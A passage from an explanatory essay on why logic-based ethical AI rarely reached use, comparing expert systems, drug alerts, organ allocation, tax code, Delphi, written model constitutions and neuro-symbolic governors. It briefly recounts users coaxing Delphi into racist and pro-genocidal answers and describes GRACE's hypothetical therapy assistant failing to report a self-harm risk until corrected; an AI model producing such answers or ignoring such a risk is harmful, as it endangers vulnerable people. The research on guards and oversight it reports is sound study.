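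This prediction is hard to test on past systems because buyers can't turn down a product nobody has offered them. Demand for a new kind of product may also appear only after people have seen it work.

A lack of buyers also doesn't prove a lack of need, since the people who benefit may not be the ones who pay. A robot that respects a resident's refusal of medication benefits the resident, but the care home pays for the robot and deals with the family's complaint about the missed dose. If a regulator required care robots to record why they overrode or accepted each refusal, care homes would have a reason to buy robots with logic-based ethical reasoning, even if the technology hadn't improved.

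## Rule-based systems that did reach use

Hospitals, banks and governments have run software built from written rules for decades. Much of it failed, but some now helps decide who gets a donated lung or how much tax a household owes. None of these programs came out of machine ethics, but their builders also had to pay for encoding the rules, settle disputes over them and find somebody who wanted the result. Their history gives some idea of which obstacles keep a rule-based system from being used.

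### Why MYCIN never entered routine care

In the 1970s, a team at Stanford University developed MYCIN, an expert system (a program that applies rules collected from specialists). It asked doctors questions about a patient with a serious infection, identified which of 120 organisms might be responsible, and recommended antibiotics.

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN with human doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis. Eight specialists from other institutions rated the prescriptions without knowing that one of the prescribers was a computer. Of their 80 ratings of MYCIN's prescriptions, 65% were "acceptable". The five Stanford specialists scored between 42.5% and 62.5%. MYCIN beat the best of them by only two ratings, so the study suggests that it was about as good as the specialists rather than better.

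The low scores also show that infection experts disagree about the right answer, much as ethicists do. But Yu and colleagues also had a standard that clinical ethics lacks, because doctors eventually identified the cause of each infection. MYCIN's recommendations would have been effective in all ten cases.

MYCIN's developers intended to test it on hospital wards but never did, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* explains why. Studies had shown that doctors often chose antibiotics badly, but most doctors seemed satisfied with their own choices. To use MYCIN, a doctor would have had to find a terminal, log on and answer a series of questions, many of them about laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. A consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour.

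The developers expected doctors to reject MYCIN, but no trial tested this. They had other reasons to stop. Two of their medical experts were leaving Stanford, money for extending the rules was hard to find, and the team wanted to work on the computer science problems that MYCIN had revealed. Active work ended in late 1978. Within five years, new antibiotics had changed the treatment of several common infections, and MYCIN's rules were out of date.

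The group's next system, ONCOCIN, built on MYCIN's methods and helped oncologists manage chemotherapy for patients in experimental treatment plans. Written protocols already contained most of the rules, but experts had to add instructions for unusual cases. Doctors spent five to seven minutes entering data instead of filling in a paper form, and they could change the program's recommendation.

Stanford's oncology clinic began limited use of ONCOCIN in May 1981. Oncologists had helped to develop it, so this was closer to a long trial than to routine use by outsiders, but it was further than MYCIN got. ONCOCIN's designers had chosen a task that doctors wanted help with and whose rules were already written down. Better reasoning is unlikely to explain why it got further, since the designers deliberately avoided some of the harder problems, such as reasoning with uncertain evidence.

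### What happened to early commercial expert systems

Many expert systems reached companies in the 1980s. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, used a telephone survey to trace an important subset of the systems in a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications. By 1992, most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third were still thriving.

Gill's data suggest that many short-lived systems had met their technical and economic goals. The most significant causes of disuse were managerial: users did not accept the system, its developers left, the company had trouble moving from development to maintenance, or its priorities changed. But these causes overlap with the work of encoding rules. If nobody can update a program after its developers leave, part of the problem is that the rules need continuing expert work.

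Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002), in *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, give examples from Nokia, the Finnish electronics company where they helped to build such systems:

- A program for designing radio circuits was relatively easy to prototype, but updating and maintaining its design rules became a problem.
- A program for designing cables couldn't produce enough different structures, and users found its suggestions awkward to correct by hand.
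- A program for configuring telephone exchanges handled several hundred deliveries. Nokia stopped using it when the market for fixed exchanges declined.

The first example fits the explanation about the effort of encoding, and the second is a case of brittleness, but the third program seems to have lost its purpose without failing technically. Technical failure may be more common than these examples suggest, because Nurminen and colleagues selected systems that had been successful.

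As a rough comparison, if all 48 machines in the survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues had entered commercial use and then fared like Gill's systems, about 16 would have been thriving five years later. The surveys of machine ethics don't report any such successes. Ordinary losses after adoption can't explain this gap, because the ethical prototypes stopped before they were adopted.

*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 expert systems in use. These records show only that each system was in use when someone wrote about it, and some probably closed soon afterwards. But because people did publish accounts of working rule-based systems, the lack of such accounts for ethical ones is slightly stronger evidence that they were rarely put to use.

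### Drug alerts and clinical guidelines

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or warnings about a particular patient. One common form checks for dangerous combinations of drugs. When a doctor orders a medicine, the program compares it with the patient's other prescriptions and applies rules such as

`warn ← warfarin, aspirin`

The two facts come from the order and the patient's record, so nobody has to interpret a gesture or score a duty. Commercial suppliers usually compile the lists of interactions. Health systems also write many of their own decision-support rules with their suppliers' tools, as *Playing in the clinical decision support sandbox* describes.

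These programs spread quickly in the United States. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *EHRs partially or completely implemented in 99% of US hospitals*, about 95.6% of hospitals had computerised ordering with decision support in 2016, up from 2.7% in 2003. The federal government paid for much of this. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that stimulus funding for electronic health records came to tens of billions of dollars. To earn one stage of these payments, providers had to adopt drug-interaction and allergy checks, along with five other decision-support measures, according to *Trends in the use of clinical decision support*.

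Doctors override most drug interaction alerts. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), a meta-analysis of 16 studies, estimates the rate at 90%. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) put it at about 80% in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

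Clinicians are often right to override an alert. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often in a group of primary care practices, and found 68% of the overrides appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that between 29% and 100% were appropriate, depending on the study. So a high override rate mostly shows that the rules produce many unnecessary warnings, but some of the ignored warnings are important.

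*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* shows where unnecessary warnings come from. Between 2019 and 2021, a teaching hospital's system generated 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions, and prescribers overrode 88% of them. A single combination of two kinds of blood thinner caused about half of the alerts. Some false alarms arose because the program looked for interactions over too long a period, and others because it ignored facts about the patient. For example, some pairs of drugs can disturb the heart's rhythm, which is more dangerous if a measurement called the QTc is already high. The simpler of these two rules ignores that measurement:

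`warn ← drug_a, drug_b`
`warn ← drug_a, drug_b, high_qtc`

The second rule would raise fewer false alarms, but it needs a recent heart trace. If nobody has recorded one, the program gives no warning. Whoever wrote the medication robot's rules also had to decide what the robot should do when facts were missing.

Rule-based systems that warn doctors are brittle, but nearly every American hospital has installed one. A doctor can usually dismiss an unnecessary warning in a few seconds, whereas the owner of a care robot would probably soon switch it off if they had to dismiss nine out of ten of its interventions. Brittleness therefore seems to prevent use mainly when errors have serious consequences or nobody is there to correct them.

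Hospitals also adopted drug-interaction checkers without proof that patients benefit. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a systematic review with searches up to the end of 2024, describes the software as ubiquitous but its effect on patient outcomes as unproven. Programs like METHAD may therefore be held back less because there is no accepted way to measure good ethical advice than because nobody requires or pays for them.

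More ambitious attempts to encode medical knowledge have had less success. Clinical guidelines already set out what doctors should do in particular circumstances, so researchers designed several formal languages that would let computers apply them. *Improving the Quality and Utility of Electronic Health Record Data through Ontologies* finds that hospitals have made very little practical use of these languages, largely because the guidelines are hard to connect to the data in patients' records.

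Arden Syntax, the best-known language for clinical rules, has a "curly braces problem", which *Retrospective checking of compliance with practice guidelines for acute stroke care* traces to its local definitions of patient data. Two hospitals can share a rule about high potassium, for example, but each has to write its own instructions for finding the potassium result. Programmers also had to choose which guideline to encode, and in November 2015 an American clearinghouse listed 486 for hypertension.

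A newer standard, Clinical Quality Language, is doing better. *Playing in the clinical decision support sandbox* reports that the agency that runs the US Medicare and Medicaid health programmes has incorporated it into some of them. As with drug alerts, a large payer helped create the demand.

### Organ allocation

There are fewer donated organs than patients who need them, so a rule that ranks the patients affects who dies waiting. In March 2023, the United States began to rank candidates for lungs from deceased donors by a score of up to 100 points:

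| Factor | Maximum points at introduction | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 25 | help people who would die soonest |
| Expected survival after the transplant | 25 | gain the most years of life |
| Blood type, height and immune sensitivity | 15 | give people who are hard to match a fair chance |
| Being a child or a past living donor | 25 | protect the young and reward donors |
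| Ease of transporting the organ | 10 | avoid waste and delay |

The weights can decide who comes first. Suppose that patient A gets 20 points for urgency, 10 for survival and 10 for the other factors, while patient B gets 8, 20 and 10. Patient A leads by 40 to 38. If the maximum for urgency were 20 and the maximum for survival were 30, the scores would be

`A: 16 + 12 + 10 = 38`
`B: 6.4 + 24 + 10 = 40.4`

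and B would come first. Medicine can help to predict each patient's survival, but it can't determine how much urgency should count against it.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, a national body that works under federal law, set the weights in the score. Its committees include transplant professionals, patients and donor families, and it takes public comment before its board votes. The network also revises the rules, and within months of introducing the score it gave candidates with blood type O more points after data showed that they were getting fewer transplants. The ranking covers the whole country, where surgeons perform roughly 3,000 lung transplants a year. A surgeon can still decline an organ for a patient.

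The lung score is largely about justice, which METHAD left out. Utilitarians and egalitarians did not have to settle their differences before the network could use the score, because the network had a procedure for reaching a decision and the authority to enforce it. This is good evidence that lasting philosophical disagreement doesn't by itself keep explicit norms out of use.

### Legislation written as code

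Legislatures also settle rules that people continue to dispute. In 1986, Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues at Imperial College London published a logic program that covered a large part of the British Nationality Act 1981. The Act's main rule for people born in the United Kingdom after it came into force is roughly

`citizen ← born_in_uk, parent_citizen`
`citizen ← born_in_uk, parent_settled`

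Parliament had already made the political decision about who should be a citizen. Some terms still need interpretation. For example, whether a parent is "settled" depends partly on whether they are ordinarily resident in the country. The program was a research project, but it showed that statutes can translate quite directly into logic.

Nurminen and colleagues describe MATIAS, a program that a Finnish bank used in production to assess loans to farmers, which involved complicated rules on state subsidies. Most of the knowledge was already in loan policies and regulations, but encoding it still took a few thousand if–then rules. The developers had the usual trouble checking and maintaining so many rules, but the bank evidently thought faster loan decisions were worth the large amount of encoding work.

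Tax is the clearest case of legislation as code in routine use. The French tax administration calculates income tax with rules written in its own programming language, M, and published the code in 2016. Parliament changes the law every year, so the administration has to update the code. The facts come from tax returns and employers, already as numbers and categories.

Code can be in routine use and still not follow the law. Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged people's annual income across fortnights to look for those who had been overpaid benefits. Suppose somebody earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and correctly received benefits in the second half. Averaging gives A$500 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, so they appear to have worked while on benefits. In 2019 the government accepted in court that such an average was not enough to establish a debt, and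 it later refunded or cancelled debts for hundreds of thousands of people.

Even a perfect implementation of Robodebt's formula would have produced unlawful demands. The scheme also shows that an authority's backing can put a bad rule into use as easily as a good one.

### Whether these systems count as ethical AI

Some of these programs fit the description of symbolic ethical AI quite well, though nobody calls them ethical AI. The lung score's priorities are explicit, people can dispute a particular weight, and the ranking follows from the weights. A drug-interaction checker has a structure similar to an ethical governor's. Surveys of machine ethics would have missed both because of what they are called, which may partly explain why logic-based ethical AI appears to be used so rarely.

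One objection is that these programs only apply value judgements that people have already made. A drug interaction checker contains facts about drugs but no duty to avoid harm, and a tax program has no rules for judging whether the tax is fair. In Moor's terms, most of them are implicit ethical agents.

This objection is weaker against the lung score, which combines competing values for patients whom no committee member has met. MedEthEx doesn't do much more than the lung score, since its rule also comes from other people's verdicts. If MedEthEx is an explicit ethical agent, it is hard to see why the lung score isn't one too.

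But counting every program with a value judgement behind it would include cash machines and make the category too broad to be useful. A reasonable compromise is to count a system if its designers had to resolve a conflict between values and wrote the result into rules that people can inspect. The lung score would qualify, as would some tax and benefit rules, such as those that balance help for poor households against incentives to work. Most drug alerts would not, although a hospital that decides how many false alarms to accept is making a small judgement of the same kind.

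Naming explains only part of the gap. The lung score can't rank patients for kidneys or advise a nurse when a patient refuses a pill. The Andersons wanted programs that could reason from general duties in many dilemmas, and none of these systems does that. Charisi and colleagues describe a symbolic approach in which designers choose an ethical theory before deployment and keep it throughout the system's use. But the owners of the systems in use never chose a theory, and they revise the rules whenever the law, the medicine or the results change.

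### What the systems in use have in common

A list of successes can be misleading, because failures may share the same features. The table therefore includes both.

| System | Who settled the rules | Where the facts come from | Who wanted it | Routine use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | specialists working with the developers | answers typed by a doctor | few doctors | no |
| MedEthEx | ethicists, through example cases | answers typed by a clinician | no known buyer | no |
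| Guideline languages | professional bodies, often several at once | records in different formats | mainly researchers | very little |
| ONCOCIN | authors of the treatment protocols | a form that doctors already filled in | the clinic | limited |
| Drug alerts | suppliers and hospitals | prescriptions and records | hospitals, with federal payments | yes |
| Lung score | national transplant network | medical records and test results | the transplant system | yes |
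| MATIAS | the bank and the state | loan applications | the bank | yes |
| French income tax | parliament | tax returns and employers | the state | yes |

The systems that reached use all have narrow domains, but so did MYCIN and MedEthEx, which did not reach use. *Major Lessons from This Work* says a problem suits a program like MYCIN if it is narrow enough to encode in a reasonable time, has a limited vocabulary, and is hard enough that practitioners often turn to textbooks or experts. MedEthEx's dilemma arguably meets all three conditions. A narrow domain therefore makes a rule-based system feasible, as we would expect if encoding causes brittleness, but it isn't enough to bring the system into use.

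Structured input better distinguishes the successful systems from the failures. In the successful systems, most of the facts already exist as prescriptions, test results or entries on a form, because somebody needed them for another purpose. This supports the part of the encoding explanation that concerns perception and data, which is especially relevant to care robots but less important for clinical advisers. ONCOCIN's users also typed in their data, but they would otherwise have had to write it on paper.

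The rule-based systems that reached use didn't depend on general agreement, so the view that there is no agreed ethics to encode needs some revision. In each case, a legislature, an employer or a professional body could choose a rule and change it later. The Andersons and METHAD's developers had no such authority in the hospitals they hoped to help. Guideline authors had more authority, but competing guidelines and incompatible records limited its effect.

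Every system in routine use also had an owner with a reason to pay for it, which supports the view that lack of demand was the main obstacle. Comparing MYCIN with ONCOCIN is especially useful because the two shared much of their technology, but ONCOCIN also had better input and ready-made rules, so the comparison doesn't settle the question. The four features often occur together, perhaps because organisations that make thousands of similar decisions tend to write down their rules and standardise their forms before anyone thinks of automating the decisions.

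The number of decisions also affects whether encoding is worth its cost. Suppose a system costs $500,000 to build and $100,000 a year to maintain, or $1.5 million over ten years. A tax office that uses it for a million decisions a year pays 15 cents per decision. A hospital ethics committee that sees 100 cases a year would pay $1,500 per case, and its members would probably still want to meet. Several hospitals could share the cost, but they would first have to agree on the rules and on how to describe a case, which proved difficult for the guideline languages.

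## Whether language models replace written rules or help to write them

Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, accept cases described in ordinary words. Hospitals that use one don't have to agree on a form or a formal vocabulary first, the requirement that held back the guideline languages.

Some argue that language models make written rules unnecessary. Learned systems can handle plain language and unforeseen cases, so effort and money moved to them. Others argue that language models could make ethical logic affordable for the first time, because they can translate norms and cases into formal rules.

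### Delphi and its 1.7 million judgements

The Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online in October 2021. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for teaching Delphi with examples instead of rules. Machines have trouble applying abstract principles that conflict, as when somebody lies to spare a loved one's feelings. Researchers who choose the principles also build in their own values, and they have less discretion when they use a large collection of other people's judgements.

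The team started with a version of Google's T5 language model already trained to answer common-sense questions. They trained it further on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, mostly by educated white Americans doing paid online work. The judgements came from older datasets, and according to the project's original paper, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the team left the workers' labels unchanged.

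The result handles context well. Delphi calls killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. A programmer could copy these three verdicts with

`wrong ← kill_bear, not save_child`

but Delphi also condemns exploding a nuclear bomb to save a child, and nobody had to write a rule about proportion.

On judgements that the team had held back from training, Delphi's answers matched the workers' 92.8% of the time. GPT-4's matched 79.5% of the time without sample judgements to imitate, and the older GPT-3's matched 60.2% of the time without samples and 82.8% with them. Delphi had an advantage because it had been trained on the same datasets, and the comparison is weak evidence about current models, which are much stronger than GPT-4. Delphi still reached 86.9% with only 0.1% of its training examples, or fewer than 2,000 judgements, which is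 more relevant to how much work encoding takes. Few programmers could cover such a range of situations with 2,000 rules, though Delphi's underlying model had already been trained on a vast amount of text.

Accuracy also depends on how finely the answers are classified. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) reports that an earlier version of Delphi scored 80.4% when it had to sort situations into good, discretionary and bad, and 94.5% when good and discretionary counted as one class. It was much better at identifying what people condemn than at distinguishing what they praise from what they merely allow.

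Critics questioned what Delphi had learned. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) points out that Delphi's training data mix moral judgements with other kinds. Delphi's answer that it is bad to drink soy milk if you have a soy allergy is medical advice, and its answer that Mormons should not drink coffee is a religious rule. The paper also questions whether anyone could say what a representative sample of moral situations would look like.

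Members of the public soon got Delphi to produce racist and pro-genocidal answers. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* recounts that within days, Delphi's developers added a disclaimer and then a set of terms that visitors had to accept. The article also mocks Delphi's answers about how much to spend on Christmas presents for one's own children, which rated $15 as reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful. These answers are consistent with each other, but they put the limit somewhere above $15 million, and nobody chose that limit or can look it up.

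Jiang and colleagues tested for bias by combining 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of the 8,094 combinations, or about 105, and 6% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the statements used "should have" instead of "have", it rejected only 0.2%. Here a written rule would be both cheaper and better, because

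`has_right ← person`

covers all 213 groups in one line.

Jiang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion and built a hybrid system. It collects Delphi's judgements of parts and paraphrases of a situation, then adds judgements based on ten written moral rules, such as the rule against killing. A solver then looks for the overall judgement that contradicts as few of these as possible. For shooting a bear to save a child, the rule against killing produces a negative judgement, saving the child is judged positive, and the overall result is neutral. The team therefore sees learned judgements as a foundation that still needs explicit principles to correct widespread prejudice.

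### Norms written in prose

The companies that make the most widely used language models write down norms in ordinary prose. Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude in 2023 and a much longer one in January 2026. In Anthropic's original method, the model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a written principle, and developers train it on the rewritten versions. The model then chooses which of two answers better fits the principles, and its choices replace some human ratings in further training.

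OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, ranks instructions. OpenAI's own rules come before those of a business that builds a product on the model, and the business's rules come before the user's. The document also contains defaults, which a business or user can change.

A logic programmer would recognise much of this, because the norms are explicit, some outrank others, and some hold unless an exception applies. People outside the company can read the norms and object to a particular sentence, which they can't do with Delphi's training data.

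The companies gave up proof and repeatable inference. The medication robot's two rules would become something like "Remind the patient when a dose is due, and respect a refusal unless missing the dose would cause serious harm." A language model could probably tell that "maybe after lunch" isn't quite a refusal, a distinction the logic program had no term for. But an engineer could check the whole logic program by hand, and can't check the model against every way a patient might phrase a refusal. The model may treat two phrasings differently, and with the usual random sampling, it may even respond differently to the same words.

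Testers can still measure how often the model goes wrong. To be 95% confident that a robot wrongly overrides fewer than one refusal in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 realistic trials without an error, and would have to repeat them whenever the supplier updated the model. The model can also give reasons for its decision, but these may not be what produced it. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) calls Anthropic's method promising but dependent on neural reasoning that nobody can inspect.

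Chatbots with written constitutions are in routine use, but they aren't symbolic ethical AI, because their norms are in prose and no program derives decisions from them.

People can also ask these models about clinical ethics without anyone building a dedicated adviser. The 2026 audit by Mitsuyama and colleagues reports that recommendations on medical ethics cases vary between models. Ethicists disagree too, so some variation is acceptable. But if a hospital's supplier replaced one model with another, the hospital could get different advice without changing its policy, and might not notice.

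It is hard to tell whether these models already do better than METHAD. Researchers could give them the same cases, but the models may have seen the published casebooks in training. A fair comparison needs new cases, judged by a committee before any model sees them.

### Whether learned systems displaced the logic

Language models can't be the reason MedEthEx and EthEl stopped at the prototype stage, because both had done so long before Delphi appeared. At most, language models explain why nobody went back to finish such systems once better hardware and speech recognition became available.

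The logical research also continued. Zhong and colleagues list work based on rules or consequences from as late as 2024. The collections of public moral judgements they list begin in 2018, so the two kinds of research overlapped for at least six years. Funding may still have moved away from the logical research, but a list of papers can't show whether it did.

The replacement view is more convincing for the present. A company that wants a chatbot to follow norms can write them in prose this week and have a system that answers almost any question. Symbolic ethical AI now has to offer enough extra reliability to justify the additional work, unless language models can do most of that work.

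### GRACE, a governor built on reasons

GRACE is an updated ethical governor for systems such as language models. Jahn and colleagues object that ordinary AI agents use a single learned function to decide both what would achieve their goal and what they are allowed to do. Nobody can then dispute or check the ethical part separately. GRACE divides the work among three modules:

- The **Moral Module** contains written reasons and works out which types of action are permissible.
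- The **Decision-Making Module**, which can be a language model, picks the most useful concrete action of a permissible type.
- The **Guard** checks that action and blocks it if it doesn't fit.

The Moral Advisor, a human overseer or expert committee, watches the results. When something goes wrong, the advisor names the action, the type of action GRACE should have chosen, and the reason.

The reasons are defaults with priorities, in a formalism by the philosopher John Horty. Jahn and colleagues illustrate them with an imaginary therapy assistant, and stress that they don't mean to encourage the premature use of AI in psychotherapy. It starts with two:

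`protect_data ← sensitive_data`
`follow_wish ← wish`

The second has priority if they conflict. A patient then writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The patient's location is sensitive, so the Moral Module permits only actions that protect it. The assistant therefore can't alert anyone effectively and does nothing. The Guard detects no disclosure of data, so it allows the inaction.

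The advisor objects that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The Moral Module adds

`report_risk ← foreseeable_harm`

and gives it priority over protecting data, the only reason that applied in this case.

| What the patient writes | Reasons that apply | What GRACE permits |
|---|---|---|
| plans self-harm in the park, before the correction | protect data | protecting the location |
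| the same, after the correction | protect data, report risk | reporting the risk |
| the same, with a request not to intervene | protect data, report risk, follow wish | reporting the risk or following the wish |

The last row is difficult because nobody has ranked reporting the risk against following the patient's wish, though reporting does override protecting data. The Moral Module therefore permits either option, and the language model chooses between them, perhaps after estimating how serious the danger is. If it decides to make a phone call, the Guard can check that the number belongs to an emergency service.

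In the published example, GRACE resolves the conflict between privacy and safety with an explicit priority, but leaves the harder conflict between autonomy and safety to the part of the system that nobody can inspect. A further correction could settle that conflict, though a fixed ranking might be wrong for some patients. The example also shows why the advisor should go through many simulated conversations before the first real one, since GRACE learned to report a risk only after it had failed to do so.

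This design could considerably reduce the encoding work, because experts don't have to write a complete theory in advance and the language model supplies common sense about what to say and whom to call. Some component still has to recognise a foreseeable harm in a patient's message, and the quality of the logic's conclusions depends on how well it does so. Jahn and colleagues accept that the quality of the reasons depends on the quality of the advice.

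GRACE is mostly a formal model so far. Its developers cite two proof-of-concept programs, one for a language model and one for an agent that learns by trial and error, and are working on a full open-source version. They plan to measure how much the moral constraints reduce usefulness and speed, how reliably the system follows them, and whether real overseers can correct it.

### A governor for robot arms

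Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, report more numbers for a much simpler system. Their governor reads a written description of a robot arm's task. A small language model, trained on one of the datasets that Delphi also used, estimates the probability *p* that the task is unethical, and the program calculates

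`risk = 0.6 × p + 0.2 × (1 − c) + 0.2 × v`

where *c* is the model's confidence in its answer and *v* is the variance of the two probabilities, for "ethical" and "unethical". If the risk reaches a threshold, the arm moves to a safe position instead of carrying out the task.

The last two terms contribute very little to the risk score. Together they always add between 0.05 and 0.1, because one is largest when the model's confidence is low and the other when it is high. The risk score is therefore nearly the model's own probability on a different scale.

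The model correctly accepted 1,173 descriptions and correctly flagged 866. It wrongly flagged 324 and missed 419. Its accuracy was about 73%, but the governor missed about a third of the descriptions it should have flagged. During training, its errors on familiar examples almost disappeared while its errors on new ones tripled, which suggests that it memorised much of the data. The tests with robot arms were simulations.

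The developers call the governor neuro-symbolic, a term for systems that combine a learned model with explicit rules or logic. But the only explicit rule in its published algorithm is the threshold, so the project is weak evidence that language models revive symbolic ethics. A camera and a written rule against swinging a heavy load near a person would probably be safer than the governor.

### Rules drafted from traffic law

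Rehan, Ghahremani and Adriano (2026) tested that idea more closely in *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation*. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, to turn driving goals into logical rules. The model lists conditions for reaching a goal, merges duplicates, and works out which are necessary and which combinations are sufficient. It also translates each condition into logic. A second stage is supposed to check the rules for consistency and safety before adding them to the system.

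Rehan and colleagues tried two goals, merging into heavy traffic and keeping a constant speed on a motorway. For each, the model generated eight conditions, then reduced them to four for merging and six for constant speed. The team considers this a success, and the conditions sound reasonable, but the details are less reassuring.

When asked about the four conditions for merging one at a time, the model labelled only two as necessary. When asked about combinations, it labelled all four as necessary, because removing any one made merging impossible. These answers contradict each other, though the team takes the difference as a sign that conditions interact. For constant speed, the model's rule was that a controlled car at a legal speed with enough grip can keep its speed if there are either no obstacles or no sudden changes in traffic. That rule would let a car keep its speed with an obstacle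 in its lane as long as the traffic stayed steady.

The translations have gaps too. "Driver maintains control of the vehicle" became, in the notation of the reminder rules,

`no_collision ← safe_front, safe_rear, not lane_change`

and the condition about keeping enough distance to merge became

`safe_front, safe_rear ← not dense`

where `dense` means dense traffic. Merging usually involves a lane change, and heavy traffic is dense, so neither rule would apply when a driver merges into heavy traffic. The distance rule also reverses the point of the original sentence. The sentence tells the driver to keep a safe distance, while the formula assumes that thin traffic provides one.

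A solver would accept both formulas, because they don't contradict anything. Rehan and colleagues don't report results from the checking stage, and they leave automatic detection of conflicts between new and existing rules to future work. Some of the "laws" that guided the model also came from ChatGPT, which the team used to extend a set of formalised German traffic rules. A newer model would very likely make fewer of these mistakes, but an expert would still have to look for them.

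### How often automatic translation goes wrong

Researchers have measured translation more carefully for temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Even careful translators can disagree about a sentence. "Remind the patient until she takes the pill" could become

`remind U taken`

where U is the standard "until". This formula is true only if the patient does take the pill at some point. If she never does, the robot has broken its rule however often it reminded her. A weaker version of "until" avoids this, and the English sentence doesn't settle which one the author meant.

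*NeuroSTAR* (2026) removed 48% of the data in the usual test sets because of ambiguities and inconsistencies, so older accuracy figures on those sets are hard to trust. Its program has several language models translate the same sentence, uses formal methods to find where the translations differ in meaning, and returns those differences to the models until their translations agree. Its accuracy on two strictly cleaned sets was 96.4% and 100%.

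These results are good, but errors accumulate in a long policy. If each rule had a 96.4% chance of being right and the errors were independent, a policy with 20 rules would have only about a 48% chance of being free of errors. When the team moved on to real driving law, the main difficulty was that the system had no basic terms for some of what the law mentions. Care robots have the same problem with words like "refusal" and "distress".

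Training can make a model's translations into logic more reliable. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) notes that purely neural translation is fluent but guarantees nothing. It passes each sentence through an intermediate form that converts to logic in a fixed way, and rewards the model during training when a verifier approves the result. This helps to ensure that a formula is sound as logic, but the verifier can't check whether it matches what the writer of the sentence meant. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), which uses language models to prove that software works, warns that some of its translation steps have no formal guarantee, so a successful proof doesn't cover the whole path from the original program to the result.

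The usual answer is to have a person review the rules, but people find this hard. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, studied the policies that set who may open which files in a cloud service. Language models explained these policies fluently but couldn't reason about them precisely enough to be reliable. On the hardest part of a review task, participants got 39% right unaided. They got 93% right with a tool that computes exactly which requests a policy allows and uses a language model to put the result into readable form.

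That is probably the most encouraging result for people who want written rules. It suggests that language models are more useful for explaining what a formal policy does than as the only check on it. An ethics committee could use a similar tool to see which refusals a care robot would override.

Drafting and reviewing rules are only part of the work. Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, call the need for extensive domain knowledge a "barrier to entry" for neuro-symbolic systems in practice. Experts are expensive and can be biased, and someone has to maintain the knowledge for as long as the system runs. Programs that extract knowledge automatically still have trouble producing it in the right format. Researchers also don't agree on how to connect symbols to what a neural network computes. Some methods only penalise rule violations during training,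 which doesn't guarantee that the finished system will follow the rules.

### Automated reasoning as a commercial product

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, already sells a combination of language models and logic. Its Automated Reasoning checks compare a chatbot's answers with a customer's written policy. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) describes the policies as the work of experts. Later versions automated more of that work. Customers can now start from ordinary documents, up to about 100 pages at a time according to AWS, and the service can generate test questions.

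*VERAFI* (2025), a paper on financial AI, explains the method behind the product. A language model turns the policy into rules in SMT-LIB, a standard language for logic solvers, and keeps a plain-language version beside each rule. A language model also translates the chatbot's answers to customers into the policy's terms, and a solver checks whether they follow from the rules. Suppose a clinic's policy lets patients collect test results for a relative only with written consent, and the chatbot tells a caller that a phone call is enough. The solver could prove that this answer contradicts the policy, if the language model translated both correctly.

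The checks went on general sale in August 2025. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct answers, which is the vendor's own best-case figure rather than an average. The nearest independent evidence, from temporal logic and access policies, suggests that the result depends heavily on how clear the policy is and whether it has the right terms. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) also says that the quality of the results depends on how well customers define the policy, and introduces tools to help them improve it.

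The checks are also less powerful than an ethical governor. According to AWS's documentation, they report a problem but don't block the answer, so the customer has to decide whether to send, rewrite or withhold it. An article promoting the product, HKU SPACE's *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows* (2025), says that automated reasoning can't handle ambiguous situations and isn't suitable for subjective decisions that need human judgement. That rules out most of the cases METHAD was built for.

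The product does provide some evidence of demand. Another promotional article, HKU SPACE's *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance*, mentions customers in six industries, but this is not an independent count. These companies' chatbots sometimes produce made-up information, a problem that earlier buyers of rule-based software didn't have. Language models may therefore increase the demand for written rules while reducing the cost of writing them.

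Most of the policies probably cover matters such as refunds, loans and insurance claims, and would count as ethical AI only if their writers had to resolve a conflict between values. But the same technology could be used to encode a hospital's consent policy.

### What would decide between the two views

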